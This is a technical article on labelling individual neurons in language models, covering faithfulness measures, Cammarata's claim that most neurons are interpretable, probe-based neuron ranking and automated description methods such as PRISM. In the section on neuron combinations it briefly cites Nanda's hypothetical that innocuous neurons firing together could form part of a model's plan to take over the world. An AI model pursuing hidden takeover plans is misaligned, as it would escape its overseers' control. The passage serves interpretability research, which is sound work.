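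They compared the two on the task of making a verb agree with its subject. Their measure $m$ is how much higher the model scores the correct verb than the incorrect one, for instance *are* over *is* after "The parents". For a set of units $C$,

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the result for the intact model, $m(C)$ the result when every unit outside the set stays at its average, and $m(\varnothing)$ the result when all units do. If these came to 5.0, 4.6 and 1.0, the faithfulness would be 3.6/4.0, or 0.9. Completeness has the same formula with the set and the remaining units swapped.

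For each of four sentence templates, the researchers selected units using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sets of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than the sets of output entries but still somewhat larger than the sets of learned features. The researchers had ranked the units with integrated gradients, which estimates a unit's effect at a series of steps between two versions of a sentence. The gap between neurons and learned features closed when they switched to RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations and needs one backward pass through the model instead of ten. The near-perfect set of about 200 neurons came from RelP. Neurons also did well when the researchers selected them without paired sentences, and results on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

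This is a good reason to try neurons before training an autoencoder. But the experiment used no labels and covered only one grammatical task, so it can't show that neurons are easier to name than features. Arora and colleagues also say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They suggest that newer designs may be helping, because gated neurons may hold more features without becoming less sparse, and mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their MLP blocks.

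### Rereading the cat-and-car neuron

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata claimed that people can now understand most neurons directly, in models with up to trillions of parameters. He had earlier helped to spread the opposite view by co-writing the 2020 paper that introduced superposition with an example from an image classifier, and by starting the OpenAI project in which GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2 XL.

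Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. He works for Goodfire, which sells interpretability and so benefits if customers believe that models are easy to interpret. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. OpenAI employees also gave the essay some of its warmest praise. These interests don't make the claim false, but they are a reason to want outside researchers to repeat the count.

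His best-known example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google released in 2014. The neuron fires on cat faces and car fronts, and for years researchers cited it as a typical mixed neuron. Cammarata re-examined the images and concluded that it responds to a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with a car seen at an angle. IBTimes UK reports that it also fires on V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires on pool tables but not on a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

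The flames and pool tables are the best evidence for the new description, because nobody who thought this was a cat-and-car neuron would have predicted them. But according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, an unsigned news report, Cammarata softened the claim on 30 October, revising the essay to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars and that the V shape is what they have in common. If so, the V shape may explain why cats and cars share a neuron but not fully describe when it fires. One could test this by showing the network a bare V and a cat with the same outline, since a pure V-shape detector would respond equally to both.

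Cammarata also offers evidence from retraining InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no neurons that researchers could easily interpret. He trained versions with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. When he retrained the original design, its deep layers were messy again. This is stronger evidence than his rereading of one neuron, because it suggests that the architecture, and not just a more generous reading, made the difference. He also varied the network's size by a factor of 300. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, whereas the superposition hypothesis would predict neurons that mix unrelated things. All of this evidence comes from image models and relies on his judgement of what is easy to interpret.

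Cammarata proposes that the remaining mixing comes from what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron comes to detect things related to what it first detected, and then things related to those. One neuron in a language model began with the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then grew to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes another case from the essay, in which a neuron fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali and on apparently random strings in web addresses. The strings turned out to be encoded text containing "pr" words, and the Bengali translated to "pr" words too.

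### What the 90% counts

From what he calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. The 90% figure drew the most attention, and many readers compared it with a 2023 OpenAI project's finding that about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. thezvi points out that the two figures are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison, from Cammarata's recent return to GPT-2 XL.

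| Count | Model | What was counted | Standard | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | neurons | the automated project's most generous measure | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | one main meaning | about 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | poles | one main job, offshoots allowed | about 90% |

The top and bottom rows differ in the model, the unit and the standard, so the gap between 1.7% and 90% can't be attributed to any one of them. The top two rows cover the same network, whose weights have not changed since 2023. A random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so sampling error can't explain much of the rise from 1.7% to 70%. The rest must come from better tools or a looser standard, but the two percentages don't show how much comes from each.

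Cammarata says that the share of neurons with one job depends on how deep in the network they are, how weak an activation one considers and what one counts as one thing. For example, one neuron fires strongly on the *Titanic*, but its weak activations include stories of other voyages and technologies of the period, such as steam engines. Some neurons also seemed to have a second job because of a faulty tool. The tool analysed only the preceding text, so it did not detect that the *Titanic* neuron often fires when the word "boat" is about to come next.

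In the sets he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, he puts the share of "non-arbitrary mixtures" closer to 97%. This standard is weaker than having one main job, since a pole with two related jobs would meet it, and the 90% and 7% in the main estimate already add up to 97%. He says he kept a number in the essay mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one.

He is also somewhat against setting the same threshold for every neuron, and prefers to rely on each neuron's own range of activation. That is reasonable for someone studying one neuron at length, but less suitable for a catalogue, because users compare rows, and a row with a lenient threshold will look more mixed than a row with a strict one.

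Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, IBTimes UK reports. Many compilers would probably agree with him about the "iy" neuron, since "iy" is a string of letters and "do it yourself" is a kind of activity. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata recommends counting a neuron with two or three meanings as a single unit whose meanings belong together, which increases the number of neurons counted as having one job.

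*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports a harsher verdict from Christopher Potts of Stanford University, who says the essay is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. This seems too harsh on the retraining experiments, which others can repeat. It is fairer as a judgement of the language-model estimates, which Cammarata published before the technical companion paper by Tigges and colleagues.

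### How broad a description may be

The disagreement over "one job" is about how broad a description may be. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay sympathetic to Cammarata, illustrates his idea with a hypothetical neuron that fires on red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, racing bicycle parts, warships, cigarette-wrapping machines and insulin. Italy produces all of them, though they look unrelated at first.

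With enough patience, a person or a language model can find something that nearly any eight items have in common, especially if the description doesn't have to fit perfectly. The one in this example doesn't, because kiwifruit grow on vines. An auditor who may search for as long as they like and accept whatever they find will conclude that nearly every neuron has one job.

Precision doesn't prevent this, because broadening a description never lowers precision. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 tokens in a 100,000-token text, and 70 of those 100 are mentions of Colorado and 30 are mentions of tornadoes. The whole text mentions Colorado 80 times and tornadoes 40 times.

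| Description | Tokens it covers | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 80 | 70% | 88% |
| Colorado or tornadoes | 120 | 100% | 83% |
| anything a weather report might mention | 2,000 | 100% | 5% |
| nouns | 20,000 | 100% | 0.5% |

The last two descriptions are true of every token on which the neuron fires, but they are nearly useless for predicting when it will fire. Recall shows this, because

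$$\text{recall} = \text{precision} \times \frac{\text{tokens on which the neuron fires}}{\text{tokens the description covers}}.$$

A catalogue could therefore limit how many tokens a description covers relative to the number on which the neuron fires. If the limit were three times that number, a description with perfect precision would have a recall of at least a third. The weather report covers 20 times that number, so it would fail. Compilers can choose the exact limit, but they should set it before they read the neuron's examples, or they will be tempted to adjust it.

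This rule doesn't catch "Colorado or tornadoes", which scores well on both measures because it lists what the neuron does. A list joined by "or" should count as two jobs unless a single description predicts the firings at least as well on new text. The V shape is a promising candidate for such a description, since it covers flames and pool tables, which "cats or cars" leaves out. The same test applies to "made in Italy", which predicts that the invented neuron will fire on Italian spectacles and coffee machines but not on German sports cars. If the neuron fired on the German cars too, the description would be wrong, even though it fitted the first eight items.

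Recursive generalization also needs a limit. It allows the things a neuron fires on to be related in a chain, so the two ends need not share anything. But short steps can connect almost any two concepts, for example cats to whiskers to shaving to razor blades. The idea is testable because it implies an order of learning. Researchers can save copies of a model during training and check whether the neuron detected "iy" first, "diy" later and "do it yourself" last. Cammarata says that this pattern has held up everywhere he has looked. If it holds for neurons that other people pick at random, it will explain why unlike things share a neuron. The neuron would still need more than one row in a catalogue that separates spelling from meaning.

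Auditors also need a rule for when to stop looking for a single explanation of a neuron, because someone who blames every failure on poor tools can never conclude that a neuron is truly mixed. Cammarata argues that polysemanticity often means only that the observer hasn't found a good explanation yet, and the "pr" neuron shows that this is sometimes true. A fixed budget per neuron, such as an hour or ten proposed descriptions, would help. It would also help to run the same search on fake neurons, each made by combining the examples of two unrelated real ones. The 90% figure would mean very little if auditors also found a single explanation for most of the fakes.

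### From single neurons to combinations

Even perfect labels would leave much unexplained. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that people may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they have the complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. According to HeadTopics, he also argues that a full understanding has to explain how neurons connect into circuits.

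According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Researchers could know what every neuron responds to and still not know how the model combines neurons to reach an answer. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

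For a catalogue of a gated model, poles are the best rows to start with. They don't require a second network, everyone who uses the same model gets the same list, and the number of rows doesn't depend on a chosen dictionary size. A pole with two jobs can have two rows. Learned features are worth adding where no pole fits a category with reasonable precision and recall, provided that the catalogue gives the dictionary's size and scores the features on the same text as the poles. This holds whether the true share of poles with one job is 90% or 50%, since whoever compiles the catalogue has to test each row either way.

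## Assigning categories with labelled examples

Once the categories and rows of the table are settled, one way to fill it in is to start with a category. Someone marks every token in a text that belongs to the category, and a program searches for neurons whose activations match the marks. Researchers call this approach supervised because people supply the labels in advance. It can score every neuron in a model in one pass, and anyone with the same text can check the scores. But a high score only means that a neuron separates the marked tokens from the others in that text, and the neuron may be responding to something other than the category.

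### From marked text to a ranked list

If the compiler is looking for a model's number neurons and defines a number as a token made of digits, a simple search pattern can mark the numbers in a text. Other categories need a tagging program or a database. For people's occupations, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* took names from Wikidata and searched for them in ordinary text. Marks usually apply to whole words, but each token has its own activation, so the compiler also needs a rule for words that the model splits into several tokens, such as using the last token's activation or averaging over all of them.

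The next step is to run the model on the text and record every unit's activation on every token. In a gated model, each pole needs its own record. The compiler then picks a threshold and counts the true positives (TP, category tokens on which the unit fires), the false positives (FP, other tokens on which it fires) and the false negatives (FN, category tokens on which it is silent). Three common scores follow from these counts:

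$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of tokens that both belong to the category and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these. For example, if a text contains 500 tokens that are numbers, and a neuron fires on 400 tokens, 300 of which are numbers, its precision is 300/400, or 75%. Its recall is 300/500, or 60%, and its IoU is 300/600, or 0.5.

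*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* mainly uses a fourth score, F1, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. Here it is 0.67. F1 equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, so the two scores rank neurons in the same order.

Average precision avoids the choice of a threshold. The compiler sorts the tokens by activation, goes down the list and notes the precision at each category token. If there are $P$ such tokens and the $i$-th of them stands at place $r_i$, then

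$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{i=1}^{P} \frac{i}{r_i}.$$

If the three numbers rank first, second and fifth, the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.6)/3, or 0.87. A neuron unrelated to the category scores about the category's share of the text, so a score of 0.05 would be no better than chance in the example above. According to Sajjad and colleagues, in 2020 Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas scored neurons by IoU, and Xavier Suau and colleagues used average precision.

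An even simpler score is a neuron's average activation on the category minus its average on everything else. It needs no threshold or training, but it favours neurons with generally large activations.

Finally, the compiler ranks the neurons by score and chooses a cutoff. The cutoff should be a minimum score rather than a fixed number of neurons, because every ranking has a top neuron, even if nothing in the model responds to the category. The compiler should also rescore the selected neurons on fresh text, because the highest of many thousands of scores are partly due to luck.

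### Why precision changes with the text

A category usually makes up a far larger share of a labelled data set than of ordinary text, which makes precision look better than it would in everyday use. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, the category made up between 11% and 50% of the examples, depending on the data set.

The neuron in the example fires on 60% of numbers and on 100 of the 9,500 other tokens, which is about 1.05%. If those two rates stay the same, and numbers make up a share $p$ of the text, its precision is

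$$\frac{0.6\,p}{0.6\,p + 0.0105\,(1-p)}.$$

| Share of tokens that are numbers | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 60% | 0.59 |
| 20% | 93% | 60% | 0.58 |
| 5% | 75% | 60% | 0.50 |
| 1% | 37% | 60% | 0.29 |

In running text where numbers are 1% of tokens, 10,000 tokens include 100 numbers and 9,900 others. The neuron fires on 60 of the numbers and about 104 of the others, so most of its firings are no longer on numbers. Compilers of a catalogue who require a precision of 60% would accept or reject this neuron depending only on how the text was assembled. They should report precision on ordinary text, or at least say how common the category was in the text they used.

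*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95. Over whole documents, however, paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were on section titles, so "heading" would have been a better label. Even counting activations over whole documents might not have revealed a rarer kind of false positive.

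### Ranking neurons by the weights of a probe

All the scores so far treat each neuron on its own. A linear probe uses many neurons at once: it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the category from the total. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, used the weights to rank the units. They trained the probe by minimising

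$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid x_i) + \lambda_1 \|\theta\|_1 + \lambda_2 \|\theta\|_2^2$$

where $P_\theta(l_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label of word $i$. The second term is a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights and pushes most of them to zero. The last term penalises the squares of the weights, which makes the probe share weight among units that rise and fall together instead of picking one of them. After training, the researchers sorted the units by absolute weight.

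They worked with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time, and used "neuron" to mean one entry of the network's internal state. To check a ranking, they kept only some of the neurons and set the rest to zero. For English parts of speech in a translation model, the probe was right 93.5% of the time with all neurons, 69.8% with the top tenth and 15.8% with the bottom tenth, so the ranking did reflect which neurons the probe relied on. However, a new probe trained on just the bottom tenth reached 80.6%, so a low rank didn't mean that a neuron lacked information about parts of speech.

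Dalvi and colleagues also counted how many units each category needed. Closed classes, which rarely gain new words, needed few units, while open classes needed many. The months of the year needed only a couple of units and the full stop fewer than ten, but nouns, verbs and adjectives each needed several dozen. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) reported a similar pattern in four newer models, where interjections needed few units and plural proper nouns needed many. In BERT, one of these models, 400 of the 9,984 units predicted parts of speech almost as well as all of them did (95.9% against 96.0%).

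The contrast between closed and open classes is plausible, but it may reflect the length of the word lists as much as the organisation of the model. A unit that responds to a dozen particular words could cover all the months but almost none of the nouns. The counts also depend on the cutoff the researchers choose. Dalvi and colleagues counted the top units that together held 25% of the weight. For tags that describe a word's grammatical role in detail, Durrani and colleagues needed 1,500 of BERT's units when they accepted a loss of half a percentage point in accuracy, but only 698 when they accepted a loss of two points. A high rank meant little on that task, since the top fifth of the units gave an accuracy of 75.1% and a random fifth gave 71.1%.

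A neuron can also get a large weight without responding to the category. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 1 on numbers and commas and 0 on everything else, while neuron B has an activation of 1 on commas only. The probe can identify numbers perfectly by computing A − B, which is 1 on numbers and 0 on everything else. The weights are 1 and −1, so A and B rank equally by weight size, even though B never fires on a number. Researchers who use a probe to find candidates should therefore compute each candidate's own precision and recall.

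The scale of the activations also affects the ranking. A neuron whose activations are ten times larger needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect, so it ranks lower. As a remedy, Sajjad and colleagues mention rescaling every neuron's activations to the same average and spread before training the probe.

### Probes limited to a few neurons

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* uses k-sparse probes, which can use at most $k$ neurons. With $k = 1$, the method amounts to a search for the best single neuron. Unlike the work of Dalvi and colleagues, the paper studies MLP neurons, in models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

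Finding the best set of $k$ neurons is hard because there are so many possible sets. One layer of the largest model has 16,384 neurons, so it has about 134 million pairs. The researchers first discarded most neurons, keeping those whose average activation differed most between examples in the category and the others. They then trained a probe on the remaining neurons, kept those with the largest weights, and repeated this with fewer and fewer neurons. For small $k$, they could also use a slower algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best set among the remaining neurons.

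Some of the researchers' clearest results were for properties of a whole passage. They found single neurons for French text and for US patent documents, and another that fires on the word *return* only when it appears in code written in the programming language Go. Neurons for two-word phrases were less specific. Many that responded to "social security" also responded to unrelated phrases, but the sum of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers tried. They found no small set of neurons that separated true factual statements from false ones, and accuracy kept rising until the probe used about 1,024 neurons.

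When one neuron predicts a category poorly and several predict it well, the category may be a combination of simpler ones rather than in superposition. For example, a model could represent a living female soccer player with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer, each responding only to that feature. A 1-sparse probe for this category would do badly, while a 3-sparse probe would do well. In this case the compiler should split the category, and the three neurons can keep their separate labels.

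Precision and recall help show why a neuron fits a category poorly. One neuron in the largest model fired on every passive verb but also on neighbouring prepositions and some other participles, so its recall was high and its precision low. Another fired mostly on verbs but skipped passive verbs and some others, so it had high precision and low recall for "verb". Both neurons fired in a fairly regular pattern that matched no category on the list.

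Sparse probes can miss neurons that belong in a complete catalogue. If two neurons respond to numbers in nearly the same way, adding the second barely improves a probe that already uses the first, so the probe leaves it out. To find the rest, someone compiling the catalogue has to keep removing the neurons found so far and searching again until the scores drop below the cutoff.

### When a good probe hides a bad ranking

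Researchers often judge a ranking of neurons by training a probe on the top-ranked ones and measuring the probe's accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that this accuracy depends on the quality of both the probe and the ranking, so a bad ranking with a strong probe can score higher than a good ranking with a weak probe.

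They separated the two by pairing every ranking with every probe. They used a linear probe, like that of Dalvi and colleagues, and one that assumed each unit's values follow a bell curve. The rankings came from the two probes and from differences in average activation, and they also tried each ranking in reverse and a random order. They tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in a multilingual version of BERT. As in the work of Dalvi and of Durrani, the units were entries of a layer's output, not hidden MLP neurons.

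In almost half of the combinations, proper rankings gave higher accuracy than the random order with either probe, and the reversed rankings gave the lowest, as expected. In the rest, one probe was more accurate with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other was with its supposedly best ranking. Someone who compared only those two accuracies would have chosen the wrong list of units. A control with random labels indicated that the bell-curve probe often won because it memorised which words had which label, so its success in those cases came more from the probe than from the units.

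Despite this criticism, most of the rankings did put informative units ahead of uninformative ones. When Antverg and Belinkov ranked units by differences in average activation, 70 of the top 100 units for grammatical number were the same in Spanish and French, compared with 13 expected by chance. This suggests that the ranking found more than memorised words, although both languages often mark the plural with *-s*, which could explain part of the overlap.

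Their other objection is that a unit can contain information the model doesn't use. They tested this by shifting a word's top-ranked units towards the average values for another gender, number or tense, and checking whether the model then predicted the same word in the other form. Shifting the units ranked highest by average activation usually changed more words with fewer units than using either of the two probe rankings, even though the average-activation ranking tended to give lower probe accuracy. It also caused more unrelated errors. This is a good argument for starting a catalogue with average activation and using probes mainly to find groups of neurons it misses.

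### Cues that come with the category

A neuron can also score well because it responds to something that happens to accompany the category in the labelled text, such as position in the sentence. Dalvi and colleagues found a neuron whose activation was strongly negative at the start of a sentence, near zero in the middle and strongly positive at the end. If all the labelled numbers came from sentences like "The total was 300", where the number comes last, this neuron would score very well as a number detector.

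Word frequency can mislead in the same way. Sajjad and colleagues describe a study of GloVe, a set of word vectors that predates today's language models, in which the two most influential units tracked how common a word is. Numbers such as 1848 are much rarer than *the* and *of*, so a unit that responds to rare words would separate numbers from randomly chosen tokens fairly well.

Topic is harder to rule out, because many categories are more common in some kinds of text. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* used probes to find neurons that seemed to respond to the names of athletes in particular sports. The researchers then computed each neuron's average activation on every token in the vocabulary. Most of the neurons responded to anything about the sport, and the one for ice hockey players seemed to respond to Canada.

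Sometimes the cue a probe uses is the word itself. In the study by Dalvi and colleagues, a probe for English parts of speech was 93.5% accurate, but a table that gave each word its most common tag, without using any activations, was 91.6% accurate. Most of the probe's accuracy could therefore come from units that identify particular words, and a unit that responds to *dog*, *house* and *car* doesn't necessarily detect nouns in general.

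Researchers can reduce these problems by comparing each marked token with unmarked tokens of similar frequency, in the same position and from the same kind of document. They can also limit how often any one word appears. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, no name occurred more than three times in a data set, and the researchers recorded activations only on surnames, because first names reveal a person's gender. Han and colleagues went further in 2026 by using pairs of prompts that differed in only one detail. This makes an accidental cue much less likely, but the result then applies mainly to the sentence patterns in the pairs.

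### Choosing the tokens that don't belong

The unmarked tokens, or negatives, determine which distinctions a neuron must make to pass the test. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* explains this with a search for a politician neuron. If the data set contains only people's names, a neuron for politics in general will pass, because the only political tokens in the set are politicians' names. If the negatives are random tokens, a neuron for people will pass, because few of them name a person who isn't a politician. A good set of negatives includes both people who aren't politicians and political text that doesn't name politicians.

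Difficult negatives are also easy to overlook in an average. Suppose the 9,500 non-numbers in the earlier example include 50 names of months, and the neuron fires on 40 of them and on 60 other non-numbers. It fires on about 1% of all non-numbers but on 80% of the months. The neuron would do much worse on a calendar than its precision of 75% suggests, and a label that includes dates may be more accurate than "number". Reporting false positives separately for each group of negatives would reveal the high rate for months.

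Difficult negatives aren't enough on their own, however. To find neurons for phrases such as "prime factors", the researchers compared each phrase with text that contained only one of its two words. Many single neurons made this distinction almost perfectly, but in a much larger and more varied text, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". On a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations fell on part of a German word beginning with "Schönhe".

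Nobody would have thought to mark that word in advance, and a supervised search can find only what someone has marked. It can show that a neuron separates numbers from the other tokens in a test set, but not what else the neuron responds to. The French neuron, for example, also fires on French names in non-French text, and many of the neurons for programming languages stop firing inside comments. Both patterns make sense, but someone has to look at the neurons' activations on unmarked text to find them.

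## Writing labels from the strongest activations and testing them

The other way to fill in a catalogue starts with the neuron. A program runs the model on a large body of text and collects the passages on which the neuron fires most strongly. A person or a language model reads these passages and writes a short description, which someone then sorts into one of the catalogue's categories. This method can find things that no list of categories includes, but the description is based on a few extreme passages and may not fit the neuron's behaviour on the rest of the text, so it must be tested separately.

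### Explain, simulate, score

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL and to test the descriptions. GPT-4 first wrote a description of each neuron from excerpts on which it fired strongly, with each token's activation rescaled to a number from 0 to 10. Then, given only the description and some excerpts without activations, GPT-4 predicted the activation on each token. Researchers call a model in this second role a simulator.

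Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, explain how the simulator's output becomes a score. The simulator gives a probability to each value from 0 to 10, and the prediction is the average of these values weighted by their probabilities. If it gives 60% to 8 and 40% to 3, the prediction is 6. The score is the correlation between the predictions $s_t$ and the real activations $a_t$ over all tokens $t$:

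$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

A perfect description would score 1 if the simulator applied it perfectly, and a useless one would score about 0.

Of the 307,200 neurons, 5,203 (1.7%) had descriptions that scored above 0.7. Feldhus and Kopf report that about 1,000 scored at least 0.8. At a score of 0.7, the predictions account for about half of the variation in activation, because that share is the square of the correlation.

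A low score may mean that the explainer wrote a poor description or that the simulator applied a good one badly, so it doesn't show that the neuron is impossible to describe. Feldhus and Kopf point out that a high score is ambiguous too, because it may come from the simulator's skill at guessing patterns. They add that descriptions tend to be too broad, and that changing the prompt or the language model can produce a different description of the same neuron.

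### Writing many descriptions and keeping the best

Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, used this variation. They labelled both poles of all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for about $0.046 per neuron, or roughly $21,000 in total. They divided a mixture of web pages and chats into three parts. They took the passages that activated each pole most strongly from the first part, and a language model wrote 25 descriptions from varying selections of 10 to 20 passages. They scored the descriptions on the second part, using a small simulator they had trained for this, and kept the best. This left the third part for a fresh test, which matters because the highest of 25 scores is partly due to luck.

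They show five of the descriptions that the language model wrote for the positive pole of neuron 8883 in layer 31:

| Description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
| tokens with certain capital letters, especially A and B | 0.28 |
| mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| technical or context-specific terms | 0.04 |
| terms from technical information or official documents | 0.01 |

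Someone who drew one of these at random would have had a four in five chance of a score below 0.3, and might have concluded that the neuron had no clear meaning. Some neurons that scored badly in 2023 might also have scored better with more attempts at describing them. The third description also shows how easily a labeller can read meaning into spelling, since *stable* and *stability* both contain "stab".

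The automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for descriptions that people wrote for a subset of the neurons. The comparison somewhat favours the automatic descriptions, because Choi and colleagues selected them for their simulator scores and the people had no such help. It is still good evidence that automatic labels can match careful human ones on this test.

Labelling the poles separately also helped. One neuron's strongest negative activations were on passages about places on the west coast of the United States, such as Portland and Puget Sound, while its strongest positive activations included passages about the eastern Sierra and beers from the east coast. A catalogue would probably list both poles under "space", but a label based only on the positive pole would miss half of what the neuron responds to.

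The test can be lenient on broad descriptions. For each pole, Choi and colleagues scored descriptions on the 20 strongest passages in the second part of the text and only five random ones. They included the random passages to penalise descriptions that are too broad, but EleutherAI, a research group, argues that simulation scores still favour breadth. In its example, a feature fires on "stop" only in some contexts, but a simulator given a broad description could mark every "stop" and still get a high correlation.

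A description that is too broad can score well on the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, because they contain few examples that fit the description but leave the neuron silent. Suppose that a neuron is either on or off, and fires only when "stop" means a bus stop. If the strongest passages contain 1,000 tokens, including 20 bus stops and two other uses of "stop", the description "the word *stop*" has a correlation of 0.95 with the neuron's activity. In 10,000 tokens of ordinary text with 20 bus stops and 80 other uses, the correlation is only 0.45.

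The passages that activate a neuron most strongly also leave out its moderate activations. Choi and colleagues observed that a neuron can matter for a particular output even when its activation is well below the range they described, so their descriptions might not fit such cases.

### Several labels for one unit

A neuron that responds to several concepts needs more than one description. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method, PRISM, that produces five descriptions for each unit. It ranks passages of up to 512 tokens by the unit's average activation and samples 1,000 of them evenly from the top 1%. A second model turns each passage into a vector that reflects its meaning, and an algorithm sorts the vectors into five clusters. Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes what the 20 highest-ranked passages in each cluster have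 in common.

Earlier researchers had suggested that neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL might be monosemantic. PRISM's descriptions of it include one about numbers and periods of time and another about indefinite articles. These may be related, since *a* and *an* occur in many quantities, such as "a dozen" and "an hour". PRISM returns five clusters for every unit, so the number of clusters isn't evidence that a unit is polysemantic. Kopf and colleagues therefore measure how similar the five descriptions are and treat a unit as more polysemantic when its descriptions differ more.

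In one test of these descriptions, a language model wrote ten passages to fit each description, and the unit's activation on them was compared with its activation on 1,000 random passages from another data set. The score, called AUC, is the probability that a fitting passage activates the unit more than a random one does, so a useless description scores about 0.5.

| Units | Earlier method, one description | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
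|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 small learned features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma learned features | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The labels for GPT-2 XL come from the earlier method of Bills and colleagues, and those for the other models come from a newer method that also uses a unit's effect on the output.

The neuron scores in the last column are high partly because the column reports the best of five descriptions, chosen after scoring. If all five descriptions were useless, each score would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, because ten passages are a small sample. The best of five independent scores would then average about 0.61. Both results for neurons are above this average, but neither result for learned features is. In Kopf and colleagues' own results, the earlier method scores higher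 than the best PRISM description on the Gemma features, although they write that the best PRISM description scores highest for every kind of unit.

The average score of the five descriptions is closer to what a catalogue's users would get if it listed every description. For the Llama neurons, that average is barely distinguishable from chance. The descriptions contain some information, since scores fell to around chance when Kopf and colleagues randomised either the passages in the clusters or the descriptions. But a compiler who uses PRISM should score all five descriptions, keep those that do well, and test them again on new passages.

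### From a list of words to an abstract label

*Darkness Visible* gives seven neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small much more abstract labels than "word fragments". The paper supports each label mainly with words and phrases on which the neuron fires, from a sample of Wikipedia text. Besides the neurons for "sequential structure" and "concrete reference", the list includes these five:

| Neuron | Label | Share of tokens on which it fires | Evidence |
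|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | clausal continuation | 88.4% | *and*, *but* and *also* in mid-clause |
| N2361 | syntactic elaboration | 84.1% | *that*, *while*, *neither*, *fully* |
| N2460 | relational embedding | 86.0% | *an*, *into*, *per* and *other* in prepositional phrases |
| N1831 | discourse coherence | 81.0% | phrases that continue a topic |
| N1245 | argument structure | 85.5% | *leadership*, *validity*, *one of the* |

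These lists are weak evidence because the neurons fire on nearly every token. If someone picked three tokens at random, N1245 would fire on all three more than 60% of the time. The fact that it fires on *leadership* and *validity* therefore hardly favours "argument structure" over any other label.

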